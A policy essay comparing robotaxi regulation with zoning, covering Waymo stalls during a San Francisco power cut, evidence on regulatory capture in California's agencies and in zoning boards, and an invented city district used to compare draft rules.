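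SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also recorded that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about the crews' experience and that it knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand. Both accounts can be true, because a car can block an ambulance without anyone moving it. Wang (2026) reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that supervisors at a March hearing watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. In autumn 2026 California enacted SB 1246, a law on vehicles that block emergency responders.

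The city's only quick remedy that Saturday was to call the company. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, and suggests that this call may have prompted the withdrawal.

With emergency geofencing, an official could have sent a message at 5 p.m., and Waymo, which suspended service at 5:55, would have had until 5:02 to direct its cars out of or away from the area. That would have kept more cars from entering, but it would have helped less with those already inside. They would have had to cross dark junctions to get out, and those crossings were producing the requests for help. If 800 cars each crossed eight such junctions and requested help at one in ten, the remote staff would have received another 640 requests. In a blackout this large,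 ordering cars to park clear of traffic at the nearest legal place would be better, but the provision mentions only leaving or avoiding an area.

Closing the area at noon would have avoided the queue but also prevented several hours of mostly normal rides. A drafter can avoid guessing the right moment by making closure depend on the cause of the trouble. For instance, a permit could require the company to stop sending cars into the affected area and park the empty ones if the average wait for remote staff exceeds one minute for five minutes in a row. Waymo already measures something similar, since it has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests.

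The stoppage count is public only because Waymo released it. The company first claimed the data were confidential, then disclosed them voluntarily, saying that this did not waive its confidentiality claim over similar figures in its quarterly reports. A city that relies on closures needs those figures every time to tell whether the order worked.

### Changing zoning by lawsuit in Pennsylvania

Landowners in Pennsylvania have an unusual way to change ordinary zoning. The state's courts require each municipality to allow every type of land use and to accept its "fair share" of development. A landowner who thinks the zoning doesn't meet these requirements can ask the township's board of supervisors for a "curative" amendment, and can go to court if the board refuses, as it nearly always does.

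The Center for Public Integrity followed a zoning challenge in Buckingham Township, in Bucks County, where performance zoning also took hold in the 1970s. In 1976 seven landowners challenged rules that limited new housing to single-family homes on large plots. They won, and the court decision allowed more than 9,200 homes at fairly high density. After talks with the township, the developers built only about 2,100, mostly large single-family houses.

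The lawsuits changed the zoning, but only about 23 per cent of the permitted homes were built, and many were not the kind the lawsuits were about. Lynn Bush, who directed the county's planning commission, said developers often base a challenge on something they don't want but might win, then negotiate for something else. The township also preferred larger houses, which bring in more tax and put less strain on schools and roads.

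Later challenges were harder. The McKee Group owned more than 80 acres of farmland next to Buckingham Springs, a retirement community of 646 modular homes that it had built on land from one of the 1976 cases. Between 1996 and 2006 it tried twice to overturn the farmland's zoning and failed. After its earlier defeat, the township had set aside land for mobile homes on the other side of town and required two acres for each home on McKee's land, which made modular homes unprofitable there. Because the rules no longer excluded mobile homes altogether, McKee had much weaker grounds for a challenge.

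Marc Kaplin, a lawyer who represented McKee, said one challenge cost "a quarter of a million dollars, easily", and another developers' lawyer spoke of needing half a million. Kaplin said a case he could try in court in half a day took a year and a half or more before the township. Both lawyers earned their living from these cases and were estimating from memory, and nobody the Center spoke to had counted the cases or their costs. But Kurt Paulsen, a land-use scholar who had served on a zoning board in the state, agreed that the longer a municipality drags out the process, the stronger its bargaining position.

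The township's delay did keep farmland open and limit the load on schools and roads, which residents presumably wanted. People who might have moved into the missing 7,100 homes had no vote in the township.

Cities can narrow zoning permissions as quickly as robotaxi operating areas can be narrowed. San Francisco's supervisors restricted outdoor drone testing less than a month after a city board upheld DoorDash's right to do it.

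### Who waits while the argument continues

A long dispute costs little to whoever benefits from the rule that applies in the meantime.

| Dispute | What applied while it continued | Who bore the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buckingham Township's zoning | The old zoning | The landowners and future residents |
| The tower at 200 Amsterdam Avenue, New York | The building permit | The opponents, whose case became moot as the tower rose |
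| Waymo's 2024 expansion | The staff's approval | The protesters |
| Waymo's 2026 expansion | The old service area | Waymo and its future riders |
| An immediate restriction by the California DMV | The restriction | The company |

Approving a project before hearing objections works poorly for buildings, because undoing a mistake means demolishing finished floors. The strongest argument for making an applicant wait is that a mistake would be permanent. This argument is weaker for vehicles, because a robotaxi service can stop in an evening, as Waymo's did. It still applies to deaths and injuries, and to some extent to taxi drivers who leave the trade while a robotaxi service is on trial.

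A drafter could use the 2024 procedure for ordinary expansions. Staff would decide within a fixed time, the approval would take effect at once, and objectors could still have it reviewed. The fixed time matters because staff took 198 days under the same procedure in 2026. If staff need more information, the rule could give them 30 days to ask for it and 30 days to decide after they receive it. On that schedule, the 2026 filing would have taken at most 74 days, counting Waymo's two weeks to reply.

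Expansions that could kill people in a new way, such as a company's first use of freeways or of streets around schools at drop-off time, should go through the slower review. The old zone should stay in place until that review ends, and the regulator should state at the start what evidence it needs.

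## Who decides, and the evidence on capture

Zoning is mostly local. An elected council adopts the map, and a small appointed board hears requests for exceptions. In California, two state agencies set the rules for robotaxis, and cities receive notice. In both systems, the people with money at stake try hardest to influence the decision-makers. Critics often call the result regulatory capture, which is an easy charge to make because almost any decision helps somebody.

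### A test for capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was a vehicle rule that varied by place, the truck weight limits that each American state set in the early 1930s. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as an engineer would expect. But limits also varied with private interests. They were higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways relied on short hauls, the trade in which trucks competed with them most directly.

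Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had been diagnosing capture too readily and asked for more proof. Their approach gives a test with three parts:

1. The decisions depart, repeatedly, from a public purpose that the critic has stated in advance.
2. The departure favours an identifiable group.
3. It happened because of that group's influence.

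The third part is the hardest to show, because an official may side with a company that had the better argument, or because the statute left no choice. American agencies must also consider the comments they receive, so a draft that changes after a company comments may only show that the procedure works. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where influence makes the regulation worse but still worth having. Abolishing the agency makes sense only for strong capture.

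Carpenter and Moss wrote about capture by regulated industries. For zoning and robotaxis, the test for capture also has to cover incumbents such as homeowners and taxi owners, because they can steer a regulator.

### Exceptions, and the boards that grant them

*The Zoning Board of Adjustment: A Case Study in Misrule* (1962), by Jesse Dukeminier and Clyde Stapleton, examined how the board in Lexington, Kentucky, applied the "unnecessary hardship" standard for variances. The board granted most requests, often when applicants had not shown the hardship that the law required. That meets the first part of the test, and applicants plainly gained. But the board may have been lax without anyone having influenced it, perhaps because its members disliked refusing a neighbour who wanted a slightly wider porch.

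A board's approval rate alone is weak evidence of capture. David Owens surveyed North Carolina's local governments for *The Zoning Variance* (2004) and found that boards granted about 70 per cent of petitions. Suppose 100 owners ask the planning office about a variance, and staff talk 50 of them out of applying because their cases are hopeless. If the board grants 35 of the remaining 50, its approval rate is 70 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the owners who wanted a variance got one. It would be better to read the files and count how many successful applicants had shown hardship, as Dukeminier and Stapleton tried to do.

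*A Study of American Zoning Board Composition and Public Attitudes Toward Zoning Issues* (Jerry Anderson and colleagues, 2008) found that white-collar professionals dominated zoning boards and that many members worked in property or building. Their presence doesn't by itself show capture, because people in those jobs also have relevant expertise, such as knowing how to read a site plan. To show capture, a study would have to compare their votes with those of their colleagues on the same cases.

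### The Huizar case

José Huizar sat on the Los Angeles City Council and chaired its committee on planning and land use, whose approval most large projects needed. Federal prosecutors showed that developers had given him at least $1.5 million in cash, casino chips, travel and other benefits. One developer, who wanted to replace a downtown hotel with a 77-storey tower, supplied $600,000 as collateral for a loan that Huizar used to settle a sexual harassment claim. Another paid $500,000 in cash for help against a labour group's appeal that was delaying a project. Huizar pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and tax evasion in 2023 and received a 13-year sentence in January 2024. Juries convicted developers' companies and a former deputy mayor.

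The case meets all three parts of the test because prosecutors traced the payments to the favours. Doing so took wiretaps and years of work by the FBI. Nobody can investigate every rezoning that way, so convictions don't show how common such deals are.

The bribes in Los Angeles were worthwhile because the city required discretionary approvals for large projects, and one councilmember could speed them up or stall them. A developer has little reason to bribe an official who must approve any building that meets written numerical standards. By-right approval moves the temptation to the stage when the council sets those standards, which more people are watching.

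### Who speaks at hearings

Studies of public hearings point to a different group, homeowners. For their book *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston to list everyone who spoke about new housing between 2015 and 2017. They matched the names of these speakers, more than 3,000 people, to voter and property records. About 63 per cent of the speakers opposed the project and about 15 per cent supported it. Roughly three-quarters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of registered voters in the same places.

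The speakers' views also differed from the electorate's. In a 2010 referendum, 58 per cent of Massachusetts voters chose to keep the state law that helps developers of affordable housing get past local zoning. The comparison is loose, because a person can support the law and still dislike the building planned next door.

A small difference in how willing each side is to speak can reverse the apparent opinion of a town. Suppose 6,000 residents favour a project and 4,000 oppose it. If one opponent in 100 comes to the hearing and one supporter in 1,000, the board hears 40 people against and 6 in favour, so 87 per cent of the speakers oppose a project that 60 per cent of the town wants. The people who would move into the new building usually live elsewhere and don't come. When hearings went online during the pandemic, which should have made them easier to attend, Einstein and colleagues found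 much the same imbalance.

Attendance doesn't prove influence, since a board may listen and then vote as it had planned. Evan Mast's *Warding Off Development* (2024) comes closer to showing cause by comparing towns that switched from electing their councils town-wide to electing them by ward with towns that did not switch. After the change, each councillor answered to a smaller area, where the neighbours of any one project make up a larger share of the voters. The number of new homes permitted fell by about a fifth. The reform was seldom about housing, so this is good evidence that the neighbours' influence caused the drop. The drop was a departure from zoning's public purpose if that purpose is to house people in the region, but an improvement if it is to let residents protect the place they live in.

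The evidence on zoning points to two groups that could capture the process, developers and existing homeowners, and they want opposite things. Developers gain from exceptions and case-by-case approvals, where they have few people to persuade. Existing homeowners gain from restrictive rules and from hearings, where influence depends on showing up. A reform aimed at one group can strengthen the other. For example, holding more hearings makes it harder for a developer to make a quiet deal, but it also gives homeowners more chances to block housing.

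### What robotaxi companies control

California's permit process seems highly vulnerable to capture by the applicant, because the company drafts its own operating domain and supplies most of the data on its performance, while the cities inside that domain have no vote.

These facts show only that companies had an opportunity to influence the agencies. Even a fully independent regulator would have to start from the company's description if it had no engineers of its own. Evidence of influence would come from what the agencies did when companies and cities disagreed.

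### Twenty-nine letters and two protests

The CPUC received 29 responses in support of Waymo's 2026 filing to carry paying passengers across 18 counties, and two protests. At least 12 of the supporting responses came from chambers of commerce and other business groups, three from organisations concerned with blindness, three from cycling groups and one from a state legislator. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the gang-rehabilitation charity Homeboy Industries also wrote in support, but no city or county government did. Both protests came from San Diego, one from the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the buses and trolleys, and the other from its Taxicab Advisory Committee.

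MTS objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks and that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, which MTS regulates. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to them. The committee added that app-based services face less local oversight than taxis, and that robotaxis would widen the gap.

The commission's staff rejected both protests as outside the permitted grounds, which they take from the procedure for utility filings. A protester may argue that:

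- the company did not give proper notice;
- the request would break a law or a commission order, or has no authority under one;
- the filing contains material errors or omissions;
- the same question is already before the commission in a formal proceeding;
- the request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuited to this procedure;
- the result would be unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, as long as the argument doesn't reopen an earlier order.

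A policy objection does not count if the request follows rules that the commission has already set. The commission set those rules in 2020, when it declined to give cities a veto. San Francisco's transport agencies objected at the time, in SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*, and the commission modified the decision in 2021 without adding a veto. By 2026, staff only had to check that Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete.

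The rejection was therefore correct under the rules, and no influence on staff is needed to explain it. Staff referred the concern about trolley tracks to the DMV, which had approved the map nine months earlier, and the other two concerns to an open rulemaking. The problem is that the rules never required an official to answer a transit agency's evidence about a single level crossing on its merits. This gap also weakens any inference from the count of 29 to 2, because opponents had seen the commission turn down similar arguments in 2023 and many may have thought another letter pointless.

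### The open rulemaking

The commission opened R.25-08-013, its proceeding for new rules on robotaxi passenger service, on 28 August 2025. The scope includes driver-assistance systems, partnerships with other carriers and privately owned autonomous cars (CPUC, 2025). The first substantial proposal came a year later in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft by Commissioner Matthew Baker that has no legal force until the commissioners adopt it. The draft sets out what each party asked for, so a reader can check which requests it accepts.

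| Disputed point | Companies' position | Cities, airports and unions | Proposed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restores a suspended permit | Waymo: staff | Mostly the commissioners, and some unions wanted local approval too | Staff, who may refer hard cases upwards |
| Publishing operating domains in more programmes | Against | For | Publish |
| New 30-day attestation when a domain changes | Waymo and Zoox against | Los Angeles and San Francisco agencies for some changes | Not required |
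| Driverless pilot rides at airports | For, with the airport's consent | Taxi workers wanted a moratorium on commercial service | Allowed, with consent |
| Publishing the airport's consent | Tesla and Zoox against | For | Publish |

The companies would win three of these five points and lose two. Tesla had argued that operating domains contain trade secrets, but the proposal would publish their outlines. A commission that did whatever the industry asked would be unlikely to propose this. But five points are too few, and differ too much in importance, to prove that the commission is independent.

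The attestation shows why the reasoning behind each outcome matters. Baker accepted Waymo's argument that the commission created the requirement to make sure a fleet gained road experience in California before it carried passengers, and that Waymo's cars already had that experience. That is a fair argument about the rule's original purpose, but a city could reply that experience on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will drive on freeways, and Los Angeles had asked for a new attestation for freeways.

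None of the five points settles whether a city may refuse the service. Staff had told MTS that the rulemaking was the place for that question, but the first proposal does not address it. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hail drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside the commission on 29 October to demand a local say.

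### What changed between drafts

The California DMV has twice weakened a requirement that local authorities might have valued. Its 2017 draft rules would have made companies certify that they had coordinated their driverless testing with local authorities. According to the DMV, the version adopted in 2018 requires written notice instead. The 2026 rules for commercial service also require only notice.

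The department said it made its 2018 amendments largely because of comments. Companies gained when it dropped the word "coordinate", which satisfies the second part of the test. The first part is arguable. The word set no standard for when a company had done enough, so a hostile city could have stalled a company's testing by declining to meet. A department that wanted a single state permit had its own reason to drop the word. To meet the third part, someone would have to trace the change to the companies' comments and show that the department's own reason was not the real one.

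The 2026 change to emergency closures is better documented. Commenters told the California DMV that its draft definition of an "avoidance area" went beyond the 2024 statute on emergency messages. The DMV agreed and aligned the text with the statute, which requires a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The comments clearly caused this change, which benefited companies. But the DMV had to stay within the statute, and a court could have struck down a broader rule, so if the duty is too weak, the legislature is responsible.

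The department was under less legal compulsion to make its other changes in 2026. The draft would have required a state permit for every remote assistant, the kind of worker who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The industry objected that assistants advise the car rather than drive it and that turnover is high. The department dropped the permit but kept rules on training and records. It also dropped a duty to report material changes to a safety case within ten business days, after comments that "material" was unclear, and stopped asking companies to explain the cause of every hard-braking event, because each would have needed manual review.

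The department kept other rules. Sierra Daily News reported that outside experts may review a company's safety case, heavy trucks remain off most 25 mph streets, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Some changes also served groups outside the industry. Transit agencies and accessibility advocates, along with the makers of driverless shuttles, won permission for small buses to carry passengers when a public body or a university is involved.

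A systematic study could show more than a list of examples. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared draft and final versions of more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted and showed no similar response to other groups. The same method would work on California's drafts, since the department published two rounds of modifications and its reasons for them. A researcher would record who asked for each change, whether it was made, and whether the stated reason was legal, practical or about safety. Even a large gap in success rates between groups could partly reflect better lawyers and more precise requests.

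### When the company's account is wrong

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff discussed the crash with regulators the next day. According to the DMV, they did not disclose the dragging, and the department learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and had not pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems had interfered with playing the video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted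 to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December.

The suspension came 75 days after the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The Teamsters, the union that represents many drivers, said the commission had ignored nearly 70 safety incidents reported by the city (Teamsters, 2023). John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners in the majority, had been a lawyer at Cruise before joining the commission. That link was a possible sign of capture and deserved scrutiny. But two colleagues voted the same way, and his former employer's interest in the outcome is not evidence that it determined his vote.

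The DMV's response is evidence against capture, since it stopped the state's most prominent newcomer within 22 days of the crash. The problem was the department's source of facts. Even a wholly independent regulator would have been misled if the only video belonged to the company and nobody else had mentioned the dragging. Regulators again depended on a company for facts after San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when Waymo at first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential. That time the CPUC also asked other parties how the stoppages had affected emergency crews, and SFMTA (2026) is one of the replies.

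### The freeway ban of November 2026

In the clearest recent decision against a robotaxi company, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo had voluntarily paused freeway driving earlier in the year and then resumed, and the department concluded that the company's corrections had not worked. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then stopped freeway service in its other markets as well, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California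 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

A department captured by Waymo would have been very unlikely to impose the ban. But the ban is only partial evidence about how the department grants permits, because an agency can be lenient with applications, when few people are watching, and strict after a video of a robotaxi pushing past the police spreads online.

### The rival reading

Supporters of state control think the main danger of capture is in the cities. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, argues that many legislators are allied with transport unions that see the technology as a threat to their members' jobs. The article cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities.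 If that finding is right, a city that keeps robotaxis out to protect taxi drivers makes its streets more dangerous.

The public record gives this reading some support. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the councilmembers appeared alongside transport workers and labour leaders. Of the two protests against Waymo's expansion, one came from a taxi trade committee and the other from MTS, which regulates taxis and included their losses among its reasons. MTS would itself be a candidate for capture if it had the power to refuse the expansion.

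Cities also had complaints unrelated to taxis. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traces that city's campaign to traffic jams on 4 July and the failures during the power cut. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego's transport officials renewed their call for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The 68 per cent figure does not address these complaints because it covers only crashes, and a car can block an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing. Two months before the freeway ban, R Street claimed that expansion has "really no downside".

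Local vetoes could create a patchwork whatever the motives behind them. Waymo's domain covers more than 200 cities, towns and reservations. If each could refuse, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, about ten would refuse, and a trip through any five jurisdictions would be possible only 77 per cent of the time. Mast's results on ward elections suggest that smaller jurisdictions might refuse more often, since the burdens of a new service fall on a few streets while the benefits spread across a region. No one has tested whether these results, which concern housing, also apply to robotaxis.

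Cities without a veto look for other tools. Culver City, in Los Angeles County, is considering zoning rules for sites where companies charge, maintain and store fleets of three or more autonomous vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *Culver City Eyes Regulations as Autonomous Vehicle Fleets Expand* (2026). Zoning ordinarily covers noisy sites such as depots, but a city that allowed depots nowhere could make local service expensive without regulating its streets. A state that rules out vetoes should check such rules for that effect.

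### Which facts meet the test

| Fact | Departs from the public purpose? | Who gained? | Did their influence cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huizar's favours | Yes | Developers who paid | Yes, shown in court |
| Lexington's variances | Yes, by the legal standard | Applicants | Not shown |
| Fewer homes after ward elections | Depends on the purpose of zoning | Existing residents | Probably |
| Duty to coordinate testing dropped, 2018 | Arguable | Companies | Not shown |
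| Emergency closure text changed, 2026 | No, if the draft exceeded the statute | Companies | Comments did, on a legal point |
| San Diego protests rejected, 2026 | No, under the 2020 decision | Waymo | Not shown |
| Cruise suspended, 2023 | No | Nobody in the industry, except perhaps rivals | No |
| Freeway ban, 2026 | No | Other road users | No |

Only the Huizar case meets all three parts, and nothing in the robotaxi record does. Several items in that record are consistent with capture by companies, but they are equally consistent with a state that prefers uniform rules and lacks its own data. Weak capture remains possible, particularly in the drafting of rules, where comments and reasons are public but nobody seems to have counted them. Capture by taxi interests is also possible but unproven. They have clearly lobbied, but they have lost most of the decisions in California, so capture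 could explain few of the outcomes there.

### Remedies

Independent data is the most useful safeguard because it helps prevent capture by either side. A city can record how often its buses wait behind stopped robotaxis, and a fire department can log when and where its engines are blocked. Such records would have shortened the argument over the December power cut, and would also show when a city exaggerates. Collecting them costs little if agencies use equipment they already have, such as the stop-arm cameras on school buses. But outside cameras can't record what a remote assistant told a car, so the regulator still needs the right to demand company logs and to penalise false ones.

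Wider grounds for protest would help with the trolley tracks, but removing all limits would invite the problem that Einstein and colleagues found, with meetings dominated by people who have the most time or the most to lose. A middle course would admit any protest that names a place, a harm and some evidence for it, and require the responsible agency to answer in writing, on the merits, within 30 days. Ten copies of a letter would count for no more than one. MTS could then ask for a rule about a particular crossing, while the taxi committee's complaint about lost fares would stay in the rulemaking.

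Published criteria leave officials less discretion to sell, as Los Angeles learned. California would get the same benefit by stating what its test of "unreasonable risk" compares risk with. Criteria offer the least protection against a group that helped write them, so the drafting record should show who proposed each number, and officials should publish their meetings with companies, unions and cities.

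An expiry date makes the regulator decide again when it knows more. It also gives influential parties another chance to sway the decision, and a company facing renewal every year may hesitate to build a depot. Under San Francisco's delivery-robot ordinance, each permit expires, but the caps written for the pilot do not. It would be better for the rules themselves to expire. A fleet cap or a local exclusion could lapse after three years unless the agency publishes evidence for keeping it, while a permit could renew automatically if the company has stayed within its published limits. Companies with poor records would then have to make the case for renewal, and cities would have to justify keeping outdated restrictions.

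## A worked example: rules for one city district

Millgate is an invented district, half a mile square. Five streets cross it in each direction, for a total of five miles. A hospital's ambulance entrance opens onto Infirmary Road, and a primary school takes up one block of School Lane. A tram line follows Tram Street, and bars and music venues line Canal Street. The other streets, including Weaver Street, one street over from Canal Street, are residential and have a 25 mph speed limit.

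One robotaxi company, also invented, drives 600 miles a day there. A state agency approves its vehicles using procedures like California's. Unlike cities in California, the city can write its own rules for robotaxis. Every limit below is invented unless the text names a source.

### Three drafts

The use-based draft is a table, and it forbids anything it doesn't list.

| Place | Robotaxi driving through | Robotaxi collecting or dropping passengers | Delivery robot | Driverless heavy truck |
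|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infirmary Road, 200 feet at the ambulance entrance | no | no | no | no |
| Rest of Infirmary Road | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| School block | not while beacons flash | not while beacons flash | not while beacons flash | no |
| Tram Street | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Canal Street | no | no | no | no |
| Residential streets | yes | yes | yes | no |

The performance draft closes no street. Its limits cover every vehicle except ambulances, whether or not a person is driving.

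| Effect | Limit | Measuring point |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the ambulance entrance | 60 seconds | Camera on the hospital wall |
| Holding up a tram | 60 seconds | The trams' location records |
| Standing in any other traffic lane | 2 minutes | Street cameras |
| Speed past the school while beacons flash | 15 mph, on at least 99 passes in 100 | Roadside radar |
| Noise from a standing vehicle, 10 pm to 7 am | 55 decibels over any ten seconds | Nearest house front |

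The operating-domain permit is a paragraph:

The company may run its Model A car without a driver in Millgate at all hours, at up to 25 mph, and in any weather unless there is snow or ice on the road. The permit excludes Canal Street and the 200 feet of Infirmary Road at the ambulance entrance, and the car must be unable to drive itself into either. The company must apply before it adds a street or a vehicle model.

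### Five events

A robotaxi stalls across the ambulance entrance for 12 minutes. The company moves its pick-up point for bar customers from Canal Street, which is now closed, to Weaver Street. It brings in Model B, a van with no steering wheel or pedals. A power cut darkens every traffic signal in the district. Finally, the company asks to serve Canal Street.

The three drafts take different amounts of time to change. Changing the use table requires a council vote, which the example assumes takes four months. Part of that time is for notice, as in Vermont's law on testing automated vehicles (reproduced by Counsel Stack), which gives towns 60 days' notice before the state holds its hearing. The city's traffic engineer can change a performance limit after 30 days' notice. A permit amendment follows California's timetable, which allows about 12 weeks for checks and sets no deadline for the final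 decision. The state agency can narrow a permit after 30 days' notice, or immediately if the hazard is imminent.

| Event | Draft | Result | Who would notice first | Time to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance entrance blocked for 12 minutes | Use table | Violation from the first second | Ambulance crew | 4 months |
| | Performance | 11 minutes over the limit | Hospital camera | 30 days |
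| | Permit | Violation if the car drove itself there | Hospital staff, then the company | None for an imminent hazard |
| Pick-up point moves to Weaver Street | Use table | Allowed | Residents | 4 months |
| | Performance | Allowed if each stop is short and quiet | Residents, then cameras | 30 days |
| | Permit | Allowed without an amendment | Residents | 30 days |
| Model B arrives | Use table | Allowed if it counts as a robotaxi | Whoever first sees one | 4 months |
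| | Performance | Allowed | Nobody, until it exceeds a limit | 30 days |
| | Permit | Forbidden until the agency approves it | State agency, in advance | 12 weeks or more |
| Power cut | Use table | Driving continues, and the school block opens | Police and drivers | 4 months |
| | Performance | Limits apply, but cameras may be off | Tram drivers and emergency callers | 30 days |
| | Permit | Driving continues | The company | None for an imminent hazard |
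| Request for Canal Street | Use table | Refused unless the council changes the table for every company | Council and public | 4 months |
| | Performance | No permission needed | Nobody in advance | No change needed |
| | Permit | Refused until the agency amends this company's permit | State agency | 12 weeks or more |

### Twelve minutes at a hospital door

The use table treats a car that drives past the ambulance entrance in five seconds and a car that stalls there for 12 minutes as the same violation, but the stalled car is much more likely to delay an ambulance. If 40 ambulances arrive a day at random times, the chance that at least one arrives during a blockage is about 3 per cent for a one-minute blockage, 28 per cent for 12 minutes and 57 per cent for 30 minutes.

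In July 2026 NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). California's answer is SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. The law lets city and county lawyers sue operators for penalties that go to the local government, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000. But the penalty applies only when a vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes (Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*), so the company in Millgate would owe nothing for its 12 minutes. Half an hour may be a fair allowance for getting a technician across a county, but it is far too long to block an ambulance entrance.

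Under the permit, unlike the other drafts, the car's maker has certified that the car cannot drive itself into those 200 feet, so finding it there points to a fault in the design or the map. Other cars in the fleet may share that fault, and the agency could restrict the whole fleet before a second car stalls. But a remote driver could still steer the car there without violating the certificate.

### The crowd on Weaver Street

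All three drafts allow the new pick-up point. California's rules would too, because a new stopping place on an approved street does not require an amended permit.

Suppose the company makes 60 pickups on Weaver Street between midnight and 1 am, and each car stands in the traffic lane for 90 seconds. Each stop is within the two-minute limit, but together they total 90 minutes, so on average one and a half cars are blocking the lane at any moment. The noise limit doesn't help much either, because it covers the vehicles and not the waiting passengers who keep residents awake, and a microphone on a house front records both the vehicles and the passengers.

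### The van, the power cut and Canal Street

The permit works best for Model B, because the agency learns about the van before it is on the street. The van has no steering wheel, which matters when a police officer has to move it. The California DMV already requires remote staff who can immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A reviewer can check that this works on the van. Under the use table, an official would have to decide whether a van that carries 12 people is a robotaxi or a bus, much as San Francisco had to decide whether DoorDash's drone site was a laboratory.

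California's testing requirement fits a small district badly. If Millgate were the company's entire domain, the company would have to drive every street 5,000 times to complete the required 25,000 test miles.

A power cut weakens both the use table and the performance limits. The school's beacons go dark, so the use table treats the school block as open. The cameras and radar stop unless they have batteries, so the city loses its measurements when it most needs them. The permit has no rule for dark signals, so the cars may lawfully continue. Banning the cars from crossing any dark signal would be a crude fix, because Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 in one day during San Francisco's December 2025 power cut. But SFCTA also recorded at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand.

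The three approaches differ most on the request for Canal Street. Under the performance draft, the company needs no permission and could already send 50 cars into a crowd at closing time. Under the use table, the council can open the street only to robotaxis as a class, so it would admit careful and careless companies at the same time. The permit can admit one company based on that company's evidence, but the state officials who review the application may never have seen Canal Street at 2 am.

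### A combined rule

1. **Closed places.** No driverless vehicle may enter:
   - the 200 feet of Infirmary Road at the ambulance entrance, at any time;
   - the school block while the beacons flash or, if the beacons have no power, from 7.30 to 9 am and from 2.30 to 4 pm on school days;
   - Canal Street from 8 pm to 3 am. While this closure lasts, the city must keep a marked pick-up bay for six cars where Canal Street meets Tram Street.
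2. **Limits on open streets.** No vehicle may stand in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, or on the tram track for more than one. One company's vehicles together may stand in the traffic lanes of a block for no more than 15 minutes in an hour. The noise limit and the school speed limit from the performance draft also apply. The city's own instruments settle disputes, and each has a battery.
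3. **Permits.** Each company needs a city permit that names its vehicle models, streets, hours and weather. It must apply before adding to any of them, and the city must decide within 45 days of a complete application.
4. **Clearing a vehicle.** The company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds. It must move a vehicle out of a closed place within three minutes of a call from an emergency crew or the hospital's duty guard.
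5. **Emergency closure.** The fire department's duty officer may close any part of Millgate for up to four hours at a time, or for a public event with a day's notice. Vehicles outside must stay out. Vehicles inside must park at the nearest legal place, clear of traffic lanes, the tram track and fire hydrants.
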